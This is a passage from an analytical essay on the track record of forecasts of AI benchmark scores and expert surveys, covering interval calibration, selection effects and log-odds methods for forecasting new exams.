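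Todd's evidence goes beyond test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. In two of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell outside his interval, both times because his forecast was too low.

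The largest gap between forecast and outcome was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to review, and the same stretch of fast progress affected nearly all of them, so they are far from independent. He also includes a counterexample, *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. It somewhat overestimated the pace; events moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

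### Intervals that are too narrow

In late 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each given as a 90% confidence interval. One question was what share of human participants the best available AI system would beat in a major programming contest.

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that readers were overconfident on every question, both those who expected human-level AI soon and those who dismissed the technology. He could judge their answers before knowing any result because some of their intervals were incompatible. For example, intervals of 50% to 70% and 85% to 95% cannot both contain the true result. He counted how many intervals covered each possible result. On the programming question, no result fell inside more than half of them, so at most half of the readers could be right, although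 about 90% should be. Any reader could have avoided this error by answering "0% to 100%".

Metaculus's published ranges have the same fault. Metaculus gave the middle half of the forecast in four cases with known results (MATH in June 2023, FrontierMath in 2025, and Humanity's Last Exam at two stages in 2025), and all four results fell below that range. The AI Digest respondents did much better, with 80% intervals that contained the result 81% of the time.

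In the combined table, 11 of the 13 forecasts that looked a year or less ahead missed by no more than 1.1 in log-odds, and 12 missed by no more than about 1.9. That suggests using an 80% interval of ±1.1 and a 90% interval of ±1.9 for new forecasts over the same horizon.

| Median forecast for a year ahead | 80% interval (±1.1) | 90% interval (±1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% to 56% | 6% to 74% |
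| 50% | 25% to 75% | 13% to 87% |
| 80% | 57% to 92% | 37% to 96% |

The best score on an unchanged test cannot fall, so if the current best score is above the low end of a forecast range, it becomes the low end. The widths of these ranges were set to fit past errors, so they may be too narrow for new ones.

The expert panel's answers suggest another correction, for disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from the uncertainty each expert stated, and about half from disagreement between experts. An expert who states only her own uncertainty leaves out the possibility that a colleague with a different view is right. If she has no reason to trust herself more than the others, she should center her interval on the group's median and widen it by a factor of about 1.4 (1/√0.49).

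### How long new tests last

A new exam has no trend to extend, but a forecaster can look up how long earlier tests took to reach a given score. A reader of *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the 2022 results, proposed this kind of base rate. The reader cited LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year.

GPQA is a useful case because developers have reported scores on it for almost every leading model since 2024. David Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023 with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in a question's field got 65% right, skilled people from other fields got 34% even with web access, and GPT-4 got 39%. Developers usually report results on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4% on it in March 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored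 78% that September, and o3 scored 87.7% in December. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% in November 2025.

A straight line in log-odds through the first two of those Diamond scores reaches 90% at the end of January 2025, about ten months before actual scores did. GPQA scores rose from 50% to 88% in nine months, then took another 11 months to gain 4 percentage points.

| Test | Released | First best score | Months to 50% | Months to 90% | Rise in log-odds per year |
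|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 15 | 39 | 0.75 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | 16 | 42 | 1.6 |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 4 | 24 | 1.4 |
| MMMU | November 2023 | 57% | 0 | more than 21 | 0.8 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | 2% | about 15 | at most 22 | 3.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | January 2025 | 8% | 13 to 21 | more than 21 | 1.7 |

The last column runs from the first score to the one that passed 90%. Two tests had not reached 90%, so for them it runs to the latest score in the comparison (84.2% on MMMU in August 2025 and 61% on Humanity's Last Exam in October 2026). DeepMind's Gopher raised the top MMLU score above 50% in December 2021, and Google's Gemini Ultra raised it to 90.0% two years later.

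Test conditions also affect the apparent forecast errors. Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU with 32 attempts at each question, but 83.7% under the benchmark's usual conditions. FrontierMath scores passed 50% on the original problems and 90% on the corrected ones, and the switch to corrected problems shortened the time between the two milestones.

The calculation must include MMMU and Humanity's Last Exam, on which models have not yet reached 90%, because they may turn out to be the slowest tests. With them included, the median time to 90% is between 24 and 40 months, depending on how long those two take. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam may never reach 90%, since errors in its answer key probably limit even a perfect model to about 85%.

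### A starting forecast for a new exam

If researchers release a hard exam today and the best model scores 8%, the closest precedents are the three tests whose first best score was below 10%. The best score reached 50% after 16 months on MATH, about 15 on FrontierMath, and between 13 and 21 on Humanity's Last Exam, so 16 months is a sensible starting estimate for the new exam to reach 50%.

The forecaster can get a score for one year ahead by drawing a straight line in log-odds. A score of 8% is −2.44 and 50% is 0, so the line rises by 2.44 over 16 months, or 0.153 a month. After 12 months it is at −2.44 + 12 × 0.153 = −0.61, which is a score of 35%. It reaches 90% after 30 months, between the times for FrontierMath and MATH.

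The interval around that 35% has to be very wide, because tests with similar starting scores went on to show anything from no progress to near-complete success within about a year. A year after release, the best score was still 6.9% on MATH, but about 38% on Humanity's Last Exam and about 40% on FrontierMath. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 88% within 11 months. An 80% interval should run from the current 8% to about 85%.

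New scores soon make a narrower forecast possible. For example, if the best score is 20% after six months, its log-odds have risen by 0.176 a month. Another six months at that pace would bring it to 42%, while the slower pace of 0.153 from the precedents would bring it to 38%. The midpoint is 40%, and the ±1.1 rule gives an 80% interval from 20% (the current score) to about 67%.

Before using any of these figures, the forecaster should find out how the makers chose the questions and how many answers may be wrong.

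### Evidence that forecasters were about right

The best-known evidence against a general bias comes from Katja Grace's 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers. It asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or winning the World Series of Poker. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's article in the magazine *Asterisk*, compared their median dates with events up to 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than expected and six were late. The only result outside the experts' 90% intervals was that AI had not yet beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

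The errors still had a pattern. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, notes that progress was slower than the experts expected in games and robotics, but faster in language and programming. Academic exams are closer to language and programming.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, mostly with different people, and the forecasts were much less accurate. All nine milestones that AI had reached by the time of the review came earlier than the median forecast, and eight fell outside the 90% intervals. ChatGPT met five of them within three months, although the experts had expected these to take four to ten years. AI had already reached some other milestones when the experts answered.

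Alexander suspects that the good result in 2016 was partly luck. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for a typical milestone moved three years later. Experts may have been giving a delay that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, largely regardless of the year. An answer of "about six years" was right in 2016 but far too long in 2022.

The 2016 experts also predicted progress on academic work too late. They did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until 2066, but in August 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) described formally checked proofs and counterexamples by AI for more than a dozen open questions. This miss of about 40 years did not count against the experts in 2023 because AI had not yet reached the milestone.

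Other track records include many forecasts that overestimated progress. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It says the misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened later. Most of its predictions concern companies, policy and research rather than test scores.

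Some of the forecasts that overshot benchmark scores were reasoned. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, had entered the steep part of an S-curve and would soon approach 90%. The top score reached only 80.9%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* accepts the general argument and finds the shortfall slightly puzzling. The models Epoch had tested solved 87% of the problems between them, so the best single model still failed some problems that another could solve.

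### Selection in the record

People become interested in forecasting a test when its scores start to move, and few write questions about a test whose scores have not changed for years. Metaculus, for example, opened its question on MATH on 4 July 2022, four days after Google published Minerva's result.

The choice of tests alone can create an apparent bias. Suppose forecasters expect a gain of 10 points on each of ten tests. Five tests gain 20 points and five gain nothing, so the average error is zero. If a forecasting website happens to include four of the rising tests and one of the others, its forecasts will be 6 points too low on average, even though the forecasters have no bias across all ten tests.

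Selection can also work in the other direction. When a question opens just after a jump in scores, forecasters may extrapolate from that jump. This may have happened with FrontierMath after OpenAI announced o3.

Forecast errors also depend on the choice of tasks. Planned Obsolescence found that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than its own January 2026 predictions, but noted that it had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Mathematics was far ahead of its predictions, while planning events and making videos were roughly on schedule. Exams are about as easy to specify as any task, so faster progress on them is weak evidence of faster progress on work that is harder to define.

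Reviews that score forecasts before their deadline will find too many underestimates. The best score can only rise, so a forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low in 2026, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030 is over. This bias affects Todd's review and the last row of the combined table. Without that row, the average error of the other 12 forecasts of a year or less is −0.1 points.

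### Does "adjust upward" survive?

The eight forecasts for June 2022 and June 2023 with horizons of less than a year were too low by an average of 0.47 in log-odds, which suggested raising later forecasts. The table shows how accurate those later forecasts would have been if forecasters had added 0.47 to the log-odds of each median.

| Later forecast | Original error | Error after the adjustment |
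|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Manifold | +15.5 points | +26.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Metaculus | +26.3 | +36.1 |
| FrontierMath, AI Digest survey | −0.7 | +10.8 |
| FrontierMath, Metaculus | +25.0 | +34.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Manifold | −33 | −24 |

An upward adjustment would have made all four forecasts for 2025 about 10 points worse. A forecaster who responded to those overshoots by no longer adjusting, or by adjusting downward, would then have underestimated the rise on Tier 4 by at least as much as the Manifold traders did. For one-year forecasts by people who follow AI closely, the record supports widening the intervals but not shifting the forecasts by a fixed amount.

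The evidence for adjusting forecasts upward is stronger for those made several years ahead and for those from groups that tend to expect slow progress, such as superforecasters. Selection weakens this evidence, since much of it comes from MATH and from forecasts that have not yet been resolved. This problem is smaller for exams that are new, hard and widely watched, like the tests in the record, than for ordinary professional exams that few developers try to improve on.

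Forecasters can compare the pace their forecast implies with the pace of earlier tests, which is a more specific check than a general instruction to aim higher. Scores on all six tests in the comparison rose by at least 0.75 in log-odds a year, with a median of 1.5. The 2021 forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 implied 0.70 a year. The expert panel's forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 implied about 0.45, and its forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro implied less than 0.3 a year after 2026. A forecaster whose median implies a pace this slow needs a reason to expect slower progress on the new exam than on any of the six, such as errors in the answer key that limit the highest possible score or figures that models cannot read.
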